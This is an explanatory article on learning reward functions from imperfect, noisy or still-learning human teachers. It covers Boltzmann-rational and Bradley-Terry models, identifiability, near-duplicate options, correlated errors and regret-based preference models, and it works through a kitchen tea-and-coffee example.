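# Learning rewards from imperfect and still-learning human teachers

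## What must a system assume about its teacher to learn a reward?

Reward learning is the part of machine learning in which a system infers what people want from what they do. The system is called the reward learner, and the person whose demonstrations, choices, ratings or corrections it learns from is called the teacher. Researchers took up this approach because for many tasks nobody knows how to write the goal down. Chess is easy to score, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Rawat and Rust point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that there is no such formula for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. Yet most people can show a robot how to clean a table, or tell it which of two attempts went better.

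### Rewards, policies and the inverse problem

Suppose someone is making a morning drink. At each moment the kitchen is in some state (kettle hot, beans ground, cup full), and the person picks an action, such as grinding beans or dropping in a teabag. The action leads to a new state, which can depend on chance because the grinder may jam. A reward function gives each such step a number for how much the person wants it. In this example, tea takes one step, worth 1. Coffee takes two steps. Grinding the beans is worth 0, and then brewing and drinking the coffee is worth 2.

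The description also needs a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of waiting. With γ = 0.9, the coffee is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 at the start of the morning, which is more than the tea. With γ = 0.4, it is worth only 0.8, so a person with the same tastes makes tea.

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and an optimal policy maximizes the expected sum of discounted rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from the reward function and searches for a good policy.

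Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Stuart Russell posed the problem under that name in 1998, but Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) note in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that control theorists had studied essentially the same problem since the 1960s. Andrew Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) characterised all the reward functions that make a given policy optimal. Economists have a parallel tradition of estimating preferences from sequences of choices. The largest published real-world use that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where engineers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of suggested routes by 16 to 24%.

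A reward learner can also ask the teacher to compare two trajectories (runs of states and actions) and say which is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies this idea to pairs of answers from a language model. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and several other kinds of evidence share one form: the teacher picks an option from a set, and each option corresponds to some behaviour of the robot. In a comparison, the set is the two trajectories shown, while in a demonstration it is every trajectory the teacher might have performed. The off switch also fits this form, because a teacher who presses it rather than leaving it alone prefers a robot that stops now to one that carries on with its plan. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that when the options aren't listed, a reward learner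 that is wrong about what else the teacher could have done may draw the wrong conclusion about the reward.

### From behaviour to belief

Taking a cup of tea is evidence that someone prefers tea only if people who prefer tea are more likely to take it than people who don't. To learn a reward from behaviour, a system must therefore assume how probable each piece of behaviour is given a reward function, P(behaviour | reward). This assumption is the teacher model. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call it a behavioural model and say that every IRL algorithm needs one.

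Bayes' rule shows where the teacher model enters. For a reward function R and data D,

$$P(R \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid R)\,P(R)}{\sum_{R'} P(D \mid R')\,P(R')}$$

Here P(R) is the prior, the reward learner's belief before it gets any data, and P(D | R) is the teacher model. The denominator sums over all the reward functions under consideration so that the beliefs add up to 1. Ramachandran and Amir put IRL in this form in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), and Bajgar and colleagues still use it in a method that learns from raw pixels.

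Suppose a teacher chooses between a ready-made cup of tea and a ready-made cup of coffee, so waiting plays no part. The reward learner considers two hypotheses. Tea is worth 1 under both, while coffee is worth 0 under "prefers tea" and 2 under "prefers coffee", so the gap is 1 either way. The teacher model is the common noisy one, in which the probability of picking an option is proportional to the exponential of β times its value. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the teacher picks the better option (0 is random, infinity is perfect). Here β = 1.

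Someone who prefers tea then takes it with probability e¹/(e¹ + e⁰), or about 0.73. Someone who prefers coffee takes the tea with probability e¹/(e¹ + e²), or about 0.27. Starting from an even prior, a single choice of tea moves the belief in "prefers tea" to

0.73 × 0.5 / (0.73 × 0.5 + 0.27 × 0.5) = 0.73.

For three choices of tea the likelihoods multiply, giving 0.39 under one hypothesis and 0.02 under the other, and the belief rises to 0.95.

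The multiplication also depends on an assumption, which Ramachandran and Amir state explicitly. They assume that the expert is trying to maximise reward, is not exploring, and follows a stationary policy, meaning one that does not change over time or with what the expert has seen.

Suppose instead that the teacher takes tea from habit and would do so whatever they liked better. Three teas are then certain under both hypotheses, the likelihoods cancel, and the belief stays at 0.5. A more cautious reward learner might give even odds to habit and to noisy choice. Three teas would then bring the belief in "prefers tea" to 0.58, and ten in a row would bring it to 0.51. (More evidence makes the reward learner less sure here, because a noisy tea drinker with β = 1 would take coffee now and then, so a long unbroken run points to habit.)

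Or suppose that the teacher has never tried coffee. They know how much they like tea and have a guess about coffee, but that guess cannot depend on whether they would actually like it. The three teas are again equally probable under both hypotheses, so the belief stays at 0.5. One cup of coffee would help, because whether the teacher then goes back to tea does depend on their taste. Researchers often study this situation as a multi-armed bandit, a repeated choice among options whose average payoffs are at first unknown.

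### Planners and the kinds of teacher

The observed behaviour was the same each time, three cups of tea, but the process that led from wanting to doing changed. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) call this process the planner. It is the procedure, good or bad, by which a person turns a reward function into a policy. They write this as p(R) = π, where p is the planner, R is the reward function and π is the policy, so behaviour splits into a pair (p, R). The habitual tea drinker has what they call an indifferent planner, which returns the same policy for every reward function.

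Armstrong and Mindermann use the planner to say exactly what is missing when a reward learner has only behaviour to go on. The likelihood of a policy is an average over possible planners:

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p)$$

It cannot be calculated without the weights P(p). The figure of 0.58 above came from assuming a weight of one half each for habit and noisy choice, because the three cups of tea do not determine the weights.

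Teacher models differ in the planners they allow. The main kinds give very different readings of the three teas:

| Teacher | How the teacher chooses | Belief in "prefers tea" after three teas |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Always takes the better cup | 1 |
| Noisy (β = 1) | Usually takes the better cup | 0.95 |
| Systematically biased (habit) | Takes tea whatever the reward | 0.50 |
| Still learning (coffee untried) | Acts on a present guess about coffee | 0.50 |

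The assumption that the teacher always chooses optimally is the simplest to model, but also the most brittle. If a reward learner has only two hypotheses, that the teacher prefers tea or that the teacher prefers coffee, then a teacher who takes tea on Monday and coffee on Tuesday rules out both.

Allowing for noise fixes this, but noise takes more than one form. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) uses two simulated teachers. One errs mostly when the two options are close in value. The other flips the correct answer with a fixed probability (10% or 15% in the experiments), whether the comparison is easy or hard, so some of its answers fit no reward function.

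A systematic bias is an error that recurs in one direction. For example, someone who likes coffee twice as much as tea but looks only one step ahead sees a reward of 0 for grinding beans and 1 for tea, so they make tea every morning. If a reward learner models errors only as random noise, a hundred mornings of this data would make it more confident in the wrong conclusion that the person prefers tea. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) includes a similar short-sightedness among its simulated imperfect teachers, along with teachers that answer randomly, make slips or skip questions. Errors can also depend on some feature of the thing being judged. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that such errors can be harder to detect because they correlate with the features the reward learner is trying to weigh.

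Methods for these richer cases exist but are not the norm. In October 2026, *Asking Smarter Questions* still described reward learning as typically assuming an optimal or noisily optimal teacher.

### What a learning teacher may not know

A learning teacher is one whose behaviour changes because they are still finding something out. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, give three examples, and the teacher lacks different knowledge in each.

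The teacher may not know how the environment works. A person guiding a robot arm gets quicker as they learn how it moves, and their early detours reflect false beliefs about the arm rather than a preference for detours.

The teacher may not know what the instructions mean. People who label images or rank demonstrations often understand the task properly only after working through several cases. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) followed people labelling attempts at social influence and found that all of them became faster and that their confidence and sense of competence rose significantly. Annotators in every group also made more detailed and wider-ranging observations. This is better evidence that they were learning the task, since speed and confidence can rise even if the labels don't improve.

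The teacher may also not know what they like. In Giles and Chan's example, a listener cannot tell how much they enjoy a genre of music until they try it.

A practice session deals with some of this. After an hour in an unfamiliar kitchen, a person knows how the grinder works, and a few trial questions may clear up the instructions. But someone who practises only on tea doesn't learn whether they like coffee, and until they know, a reward learner cannot infer it from their choices. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the problem of learning rewards from a person who starts out acting suboptimally and improves while the reward learner watches.

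### Different rewards, the same behaviour

Suppose now that the teacher model is exactly right and the data are unlimited. The reward may still not be identifiable, meaning that the data cannot pin it down. The best-known reason is potential shaping, which Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999 in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Choose any function Φ that gives a number, a "potential", to each state, with 0 for states where the task is over. Then change the reward of every step from state s to state s′ as follows:

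$$R_2(s,a,s') = R_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Every optimal policy stays optimal, because a bonus for entering a state comes back out as a charge for leaving it.

In the kitchen example, with γ = 0.9, the state "beans ground" gets a potential of 1 and every other state gets 0. Tea keeps its reward of 1. The reward for grinding the beans rises from 0 to 0.9, and the reward for brewing and drinking the coffee falls from 2 to 1. The route to coffee is still worth 0.9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8. The original reward function fits a person who likes coffee twice as much as tea and doesn't care about grinding, while the new one fits a person who likes the two drinks equally and enjoys grinding. Both people behave alike, and if their choices are noisy, they make the same mistakes equally often.

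*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows how much ambiguity about the reward each kind of evidence leaves. If β is known, the complete policy of a noisily rational teacher determines the reward up to potential shaping and shifts of reward between an action's possible outcomes that keep the average the same. For example, if a coffee machine is equally likely to produce a strong cup or a weak one, a reward of 2 for either cup leads to the same behaviour as a reward of 4 for the strong cup and 0 for the weak one.

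Comparisons can do better if the teacher will compare parts of a morning as well as whole ones. If the two people above choose between drinking tea and only grinding some beans, then at β = 1 the first picks tea with probability 0.73 and the second with probability 0.52, so the system can tell them apart with enough answers. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of this kind determine the reward of every step that can occur. They add that the result depends heavily on the noise having exactly the assumed form.

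How much the remaining ambiguity matters depends on how the reward will be used. A system that uses it in the same kitchen, with the same discount factor, loses nothing, because the same drink is best under every candidate. Changing either can make the ambiguity matter. If the coffee machine breaks and makes only weak cups, the coffee is worth 2 under one candidate and 0 under the other. If γ drops to 0.4, the first of the two people above should make tea and the second should still make coffee. Skalse and colleagues show that wherever the transition probabilities differ between the old environment and the new one, a reward that fits the old data perfectly may assign any values at all to the new situation.

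Not knowing the teacher's errors is a different problem, and it arises even when the environment stays the same. A person who always makes tea instead of coffee may like tea and choose well. They may be acting from habit, in which case their reward function could be anything. It is even logically possible that they dislike tea and reliably choose the worse drink. A system serving this person in the same kitchen tomorrow should bring tea in the first case and coffee in the last. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that observing an optimal teacher in enough different environments can resolve much of the ordinary ambiguity, but observing a teacher of unknown rationality in more environments may not help. They also prove that preferring simple explanations does not solve the problem.

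A system still needs to know the planner even when a reward function fits the teacher's behaviour well. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) calls an IRL problem well-specified when some candidate reward function reproduces the expert's behaviour exactly, and misspecified otherwise. That test is sensible for a system that only has to imitate, but too weak for one that has to find out what somebody wants. For example, someone who drinks tea out of habit may prefer coffee, but a reward function that puts tea far enough above coffee would still reproduce their choices as closely as required.

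## What is the standard model of a noisy teacher, and does it fit people?

Researchers call the noisy teacher Boltzmann-rational, after a formula in physics with the same exponential shape. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) calls this the most common model of human feedback in reward learning.

### The formula

Suppose that a teacher chooses from a set C, and that option c brings reward r(c). The probability of choosing c is

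$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))}$$

Only differences in reward matter, because an amount added to every option cancels out.

The options can be single actions or whole trajectories. In the action version the teacher chooses afresh in every state, and the reward gives way to Q\*(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on:

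$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \exp(\beta\, Q^*(s,a))$$

In the kitchen with γ = 0.9, making tea is worth 1 and grinding beans for coffee is worth 1.8. A teacher with β = 1 grinds beans with probability 0.69, and one with β = 5 with probability 0.98. Q\* is the value of an action if the teacher makes no mistakes afterwards. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a variant whose action values account for later mistakes.

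The trajectory version treats a whole trajectory ξ as one choice, with probability proportional to exp(β r(ξ)). Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that people can't choose a whole trajectory in advance when chance affects the outcome, for example when the grinder may jam halfway through. They therefore use the action version for demonstrations.

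With just two options, A and B, the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\beta\,(r(A) - r(B)))}$$

At β = 1, a gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Under the model, the odds in two comparisons can also determine the odds in a third. If a teacher picks tea over coffee at odds of two to one, and coffee over cocoa at two to one, they must pick tea over cocoa at four to one.

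Real data can break this rule. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example with three answers in a circle, where people prefer each answer to the next with probability 2/3. Under any reward function, the log-odds around the circle must add up to zero, but here they add up to 3 log 2, so no reward function fits all three comparisons. The example pools many people's judgments, and pooled preferences could form a circle even if each person followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

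### Where the formula comes from

The formula goes back to a choice rule that the psychologist Duncan Luce published in 1959. Luce gave each option c a positive desirability v(c) and set the probability of choosing it equal to its share of the total, v(c) / Σ v(c′). If desirability is the exponential of reward, this is the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. Under Luce's rule, the odds between two options don't depend on which other options are available.

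Economists often derive the same formula by assuming random errors. In the version Dong and colleagues use, the teacher sees each option's value with an independent random error from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) and picks the option that looks best. The difference between two such errors has exactly the distribution that produces the Bradley-Terry model.

Inverse reinforcement learning took up the formula in two forms. In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir used it as the likelihood in Bayes' rule. A year later, Brian Ziebart and colleagues published *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which starts from the average features of the demonstrations, such as miles driven on motorways. Many probability distributions over trajectories match those averages, and they chose the most spread-out one. In a predictable environment, this distribution gives each trajectory a probability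 proportional to the exponential of its reward.

None of this explains why a person should behave in such a way. One explanation, which Cundy and Filan take from work by Ortega and Braun in 2013, is that thinking is costly. Suppose a teacher would take each option with some default probability p₀ if they didn't think at all. Thinking moves these probabilities to p, and the further they move, the more effort it takes. The teacher picks p to maximise

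$$\sum_c p(c)\, r(c) \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta} \sum_c p(c) \log \frac{p(c)}{p_0(c)}$$

The left-hand sum is the expected reward. The right-hand sum is the relative entropy, a standard measure of how far p has moved from p₀, and 1/β is the price of each unit. To find the maximum, differentiate with respect to p(c), with a multiplier λ to keep the probabilities adding up to 1:

$$r(c) - \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log \frac{p(c)}{p_0(c)} + 1\right) - \lambda = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p(c) \propto p_0(c)\, \exp(\beta\, r(c))$$

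If the default is the same for every option, p₀ cancels and the Boltzmann formula remains.

For example, suppose tea is worth 1 and coffee 0, the teacher chooses each half the time by default, and β = 1. A teacher who doesn't think gets 0.5 on average. One who thinks until the probability of choosing tea is 0.73 gets 0.73 on average, minus 0.11 for the effort of thinking, which leaves 0.62. Thinking until certain brings 1 minus 0.69, which leaves 0.31, so the teacher does better to stop at 0.73 and sometimes choose coffee.

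Assuming an even default can lead a reward learner to infer the wrong preference. Suppose habit gives a teacher a default probability of 0.9 for tea, but coffee is worth 1 more to them. They will still take tea 77% of the time, and a learner that assumes an even default would conclude that tea is worth 1.2 more than coffee.

Jeon and colleagues derive the Boltzmann formula in a related way. They assume a teacher who is satisfied with an average reward within ε of the best possible. Of all the ways of choosing that meet this condition, the Boltzmann formula gives the most spread-out choices, and a larger ε means a lower β.

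Both derivations leave out the important case of a person who is wrong about the value of an action. The r in the formula is the true reward, so, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues object, a perfectly Boltzmann-rational teacher would have to know the value of every action exactly. The derivations suit a person who knows these values but doesn't always make the effort to choose well.

### β and the size of the reward

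In the formula, β and the reward appear only as a product. A teacher with β = 1 whose reward for tea is 1 higher than for coffee chooses tea 73% of the time, and so does a teacher with β = 0.5 whose reward for tea is 2 higher. We therefore can't distinguish these two teachers by observing more choices of the same kind, no matter how many.

Researchers usually settle the matter by convention. Dong and colleagues set the noise level to 1. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) mostly leaves β out, because rescaling the reward has the same effect as changing β unless the choices are free of noise. These conventions are harmless with one teacher and one kind of evidence, since doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best.

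The convention does matter when a system combines several people's rewards. Suppose one person takes tea 95% of the time, and another takes coffee 73% of the time. The tea drinker may care three times as much about which drink they get, or may choose more carefully. A system that adds up their rewards to pick one drink for both has to distinguish these cases, but it can't do so from their choices.

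A prior belief about the size of rewards can also break the tie. In the three-teas example, the drinks' rewards differed by 1 under both hypotheses, so setting β = 1 specified how reliable the teacher was.

### One formula for many kinds of evidence

To treat every kind of evidence as a choice from a set, as Jeon and colleagues do, a system needs a reward for each option. A push on a robot's arm has no obvious reward, because reward functions score what the robot does, not what the person does. Their solution is a grounding function ψ, which maps each thing the teacher could do to a robot trajectory. They call feedback of this kind a reward-rational choice:

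$$P(c \mid r, C) \propto \exp(\beta\, r(\psi(c)))$$

| Evidence | What the teacher could have chosen | What the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Either of two trajectories | The trajectory itself |
| Demonstration | Any possible trajectory | The trajectory itself |
| Correction | Any push on the robot | The robot's path, bent to follow the push |
| Reward or punishment | +1 or −1 | The path the robot took, or the one the teacher expected |

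A person who corrects a robot pushes it at only one moment. The grounding function spreads that push smoothly along the rest of the path, and the reward learner infers that the teacher probably prefers the resulting path to the ones other pushes would have produced. Punishment should be read less literally, because studies have found that people reward and punish a robot according to how well it does relative to their expectations. A −1 therefore means "worse than I expected", and a robot could receive one for a fairly good path.

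If a teacher gives several kinds of evidence, and the pieces are independent given the reward, the reward learner multiplies their probabilities. Each kind i can have its own βᵢ. Because all the kinds refer to the same reward, the learner can estimate from the data how much more reliable one kind is than another, although the overall scale of the βᵢ is still a convention.

Researchers still use this framework. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) used it to compare how far different kinds of evidence narrow down the reward. They took the limit in which the teacher makes no mistakes, so every piece of evidence rules out some reward functions. With five pieces of evidence of each kind, demonstrations ruled out the most, because one demonstration ranks a trajectory above every alternative. With unlimited evidence,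 comparisons ruled out the most, because they can rank any two trajectories.

### Fitting β to each kind of feedback

Researchers often set β to 1 or another fixed value for every kind of feedback, even though demonstrating a task can be much harder than comparing two finished attempts. Ghosal and colleagues tested how much this harms reward learning.

Their task was a 10-by-10 grid of coloured tiles with a goal in one corner. Each of four colours carried its own reward, and the reward learner had to infer these from demonstrations, comparisons or emergency stops. In the simulations, the teacher first gave five pieces of calibration feedback for each of four reward functions the system already knew, and the system chose the β that made this feedback most probable. It then used that β to infer an unknown reward from five further pieces of feedback. The researchers scored the result by regret,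 where 0 means doing as well as with the true reward and 1 means doing no better than acting at random.

When the simulated teacher was much noisier than β = 1, fitting β gave clearly lower regret than the default and did about as well as knowing the true β. Overestimating β also did more harm than underestimating it. To see why, suppose that coffee is worth 1 more than tea to the teacher, who slips and takes tea. Starting from an even prior, a reward learner that assumes β = 1 lowers the probability of "prefers coffee" to 0.27, while one that assumes β = 5 lowers it to 0.007. Assuming too low a β slows learning, but a single slip doesn't make the learner nearly certain of the wrong answer.

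Fitting β also helped with some simulated teachers whose errors were systematic. For teachers who were both short-sighted and fixated on the most intense moment of an experience, regret was 0.37 with the default β and 0.11 with a fitted one. A system with a perfect model of the bias reached 0.05. But fitting β did not help when the teachers were over-optimistic about what would happen.

Ghosal and colleagues then ran a study with seven people. Each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions, which were displayed on the screen. The researchers deliberately made the demonstrations hard by having the game advance six times a second and the player's marker keep sliding in its last direction if they pressed nothing. The comparisons had no time limit, and people could see how many steps each path spent on each colour. The researchers inferred each reward function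 using a β fitted to the same person's feedback on the other four.

Fitting β improved on the default for demonstrations (p = 0.02). It made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The clearest gain came when the system could choose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001), because a system that overrates demonstrations requests them when a comparison would be more informative. This is consistent with the simulations, in which demonstrations were the most informative kind of feedback from a reliable teacher, but comparisons were more informative from an unreliable one. A careless demonstrator can do anything, and much of it is uninformative, whereas a well-chosen comparison limits them to two options that differ in a way that matters.

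This is good evidence that one β doesn't suit every task, although the study had only seven people and its interface was built to make demonstrations difficult. The researchers also acknowledge that calibration has a practical limit, because it requires giving a person a reward function and asking them to pursue it. That is easy when the rewards are points on a screen, but a person can't start preferring coffee on request so that a robot can measure how reliably they choose it.

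### Near-duplicate options

A fitted β changes how strongly a teacher favours better options. It can't help when the trouble lies in how many options there are.

Suppose a walker can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, and both routes are equally good. The formula gives each a probability of 0.5. If there are instead nine almost identical routes on the right, all as good as the one on the left, each of the ten routes gets a probability of 0.1. The probability of going right rises to 90%, even though the walker's tastes haven't changed. Changing β makes no difference, because all the rewards are equal.

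The economist Gerard Debreu raised this objection to Luce's rule in 1960. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, argue that it is especially serious in robotics. Luce had a few distinct options in mind, but a robot arm can follow a continuum of paths, each with near-duplicates.

To test whether people behave as the formula predicts, they asked 80 people recruited online to choose a route across a small grid, and excluded three who failed an attention check. One group saw one good route on the left and one on the right, and 47.5% chose the left. Another group saw the same left-hand route but three similar routes on the right. Based on the first group's choices, the Boltzmann model predicts that 23% of the second group would go left, but 41% did.

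The correction that Bobu and colleagues propose, called LESS (for "limiting errors due to similar selections"), divides each trajectory's weight by how crowded its neighbourhood is:

$$p(\xi) \propto \frac{\exp(R(\xi))}{\int s(\xi, \xi')\, d\xi'}$$

Here s measures the similarity between two trajectories' features. In the example with ten routes, each right-hand route has nine routes in its neighbourhood, counting itself, so it gets a ninth of its former weight. The nine right-hand routes then have the same total weight as the one on the left, and the probability of going left returns to 0.5.

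LESS predicts that 47.5% of people in the experiment would still go left. The observed 41% differs significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS prediction. However, that group had only 37 people, too few to detect a modest error in LESS. The result shows that the standard formula counts near-duplicates too heavily, but not how much they should count.

The same flaw distorts what a robot infers. A demonstration in a crowded region has many good alternatives, so the Boltzmann model gives it a low probability under every reward function. A robot using the model therefore learns too little from that demonstration, and too much from one in a sparse region. In simulations by Bobu and colleagues, LESS inferred the reward better than the Boltzmann model when the demonstrations followed LESS, and worse when they followed the Boltzmann model.

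They also had 12 people guide a robot arm that carried a coffee mug. A computer can't list every path the arm might take, so it uses a sample, and its conclusion can depend on which paths are in that sample. On a task where people kept the mug away from a laptop, LESS gave more consistent results from a single demonstration when the samples were small. When the researchers pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, the Boltzmann model was more consistent. Neither result shows which model was right about what people wanted, because nobody knew the true reward.

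The problem of near-duplicates largely disappears when the teacher compares only two options. Similarity is symmetric, so the LESS correction is the same for both options and cancels, leaving the Bradley-Terry model.

### Errors that repeat

The formula also treats every choice as an independent random draw. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) points out that using a single fixed β means assuming that people's errors are uniform random noise rather than bias.

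*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) illustrates this with a person who walks to work by one of three routes. Route B is the best, and the observer knows the walker's reward function. For four days the walker takes route A. Most people would predict route A again on the fifth day, but the standard model still predicts route B with high confidence, because it assumes that past actions carry no information about the next one, given the reward and the present state.

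Their alternative keeps the exponential but applies it to whole policies:

$$p(\pi) \propto \exp(\beta\, J(\pi))$$

where J(π) is the expected total reward of following policy π. The teacher in effect draws a way of behaving once and then sticks to it. An observer starts with this distribution over policies and updates it by Bayes' rule after each action, so four days on route A make policies that favour route A much more probable.

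This matters even more when the reward is unknown. Suppose a walker is e times (about 2.7 times) as likely to choose the better of two routes as the worse one. If the walker chose independently on each of the four mornings, the choices would favour a preference for A by e⁴ to 1, or about 55 to 1. If the walker settled on a route once, with the same reliability, the four mornings reflect only one choice, and the odds stay at about 2.7 to 1.

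Computing the distribution is hard because there are far more policies than trajectories. Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network that takes the current state and a random vector as input, so that each vector produces a different policy. The training favoured high-reward policies but also kept them varied. They then used thousands of simulated runs from these policies to train another network, which predicts a person's next action from their earlier ones.

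They tested it on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. On all three kitchen layouts, the standard Boltzmann model predicted players' actions no better than chance. The policy version did nearly as well as a model trained on recordings of other people, even though it was trained without human data and could adapt only during the current game, which lasted about three minutes.

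The comparison with chance makes the standard model look worse than it is. Most of the recorded actions were "stay", in which the player did nothing, so a model can score well by predicting "stay" most of the time. Even a version with no information about the reward did well this way. When the researchers removed the "stay" actions, the standard model's predictions improved, but the policy version still did better.

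That is strong evidence that people's errors are correlated over time. It is only indirect evidence about reward learning, because the game's reward was known and Laidlaw and Dragan left inferring unknown rewards to later work. They argue that we can't trust a model to infer the reward from behaviour if it can't explain behaviour when the reward is known.

### What people compare

When people compare two clips, the usual model assumes that they add up the reward within each clip and tend to prefer the larger sum. Suppose every step in a game gives a reward of −1 until the player reaches a goal. In one clip, a player starts five steps from the goal and takes two steps towards it. In the other, a player starts from the same place and takes two steps away. Both clips total −2, so the model predicts that people will be indifferent between them.

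Knox and colleagues doubt that people judge in this way. They propose that people look at how good the decisions were. Their measure is the regret of a clip σ, which is the sum of what each action gives up compared with the best available action:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \left[ V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t) \right]$$

V\*(s) is the value of state s to someone who acts optimally from there. The probability of preferring a clip then follows the Bradley-Terry formula, with minus the regret in place of the summed reward. In the example, the player who walks towards the goal has zero regret. The player who walks away takes 2 steps and finishes 7 steps from the goal, so their route needs 9 steps in total instead of 5, and the regret is 4. At β = 1, the regret model predicts that 98% of answers will favour the player who walks towards the goal.

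The two models agree if both clips start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance. They disagree most about short clips from the middle of a task. Suppose one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends before the crash, while another shows a car swerving away but scraping the wall. Summed reward favours the first car because only the second has been penalised so far.

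Knox and colleagues also prove that summed reward can leave the goal itself undetermined. If both clips in every comparison have the same length, then adding a constant to the reward of every step changes no answer. But in the game above, adding 2 turns a cost of 1 per step into a gain of 1, and the best policy is then never to reach the goal. (The result of Skalse and colleagues that unlimited comparisons pin down the reward of every step depends on comparing pieces of different lengths.)

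Even a perfectly consistent teacher's comparisons can fail to determine the best policy. Suppose a gamble wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability, while the safe option gives 0. The gamble is worth taking, but it wouldn't be if the prize were 9. In both cases, a noiseless teacher who compares outcomes ranks the win first, the safe option second and the loss last. A noisy teacher reveals more, because how often they get a comparison wrong shows how much the two outcomes differ in value.

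The regret model avoids both problems. Optimal clips have a regret of 0 and all others have more, so unlimited comparisons reveal which clips, and therefore which policies, are optimal. The proof requires only that people prefer the clip with lower regret more than half the time and are evenly split when the regrets are equal, so it doesn't depend on the Boltzmann formula.

Knox and colleagues tested which model fits people by asking workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks, to compare clips from a delivery game on a grid. Each move subtracted 1 from the reward on white road and 2 on brick, while coins added a little and roadblocks subtracted a little. Reaching the destination added 50, and running into a sheep subtracted 50. The regret model predicted people's answers better than summed reward did, and the reward functions learned with it led to policies that performed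 better on the game's true reward.

This game involved no chance, so it can't show how people judge a good decision that turns out badly. The regret model predicts that people will prefer not buying a lottery ticket to buying one that wins. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, and that training or the design of the interface may influence which they judge. The model also assumes that teachers immediately recognise a good decision, which is less likely when they don't know the task well.

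If people do judge by regret, a system that assumes they judge by summed reward will learn each action's advantage instead of its reward. The advantage, Q\* − V\*, is how much worse the action is than the best one. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) studies this case. In the kitchen with γ = 0.9, grinding beans would score 0 and making tea would score 1 − 1.8 = −0.8. A system that maximises these scores makes coffee, as it should. But if the coffee machine breaks, grinding beans still scores higher than making tea, because the scores reflect the best plan in the old kitchen, not how much the person likes each drink.

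### Why the model persists

Despite these failures, the standard formula partly fits people. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* grants that it misses some nuances of human decisions, but points out that it predicts more errors when two options are close in value. Cundy and Filan note that researchers have also used the formula to explain how people bet and how they look at advertisements.

The model is also easy to fit. The probability of a comparison has only two terms and changes smoothly with the reward, so a computer can improve its estimate in small steps. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the likelihood has no false peaks where the search could get stuck.

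The formula also allows for slips, unlike the assumption of an optimal teacher. If a teacher chooses tea nine times and coffee once, the best estimate at β = 1 is that tea is worth 2.2 more than coffee. However badly one answer clashes with the rest, its effect on the estimate is limited to an amount proportional to β.

Each alternative has an additional requirement. LESS needs a measure of which trajectories people regard as similar. The policy distribution requires training a network to represent a population of policies, and the published tests supplied the reward in advance. The regret model needs the optimal values under every reward function the system considers, which means solving the task again each time the reward estimate changes, and Knox and colleagues used an approximation in their experiments.

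## How are a teacher's systematic errors modelled?

The noisy model doesn't include the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) illustrates this with a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Nobody would conclude that the student wanted to lose sleep and miss the deadline. But a reward learner that uses the noisy model can't tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later.

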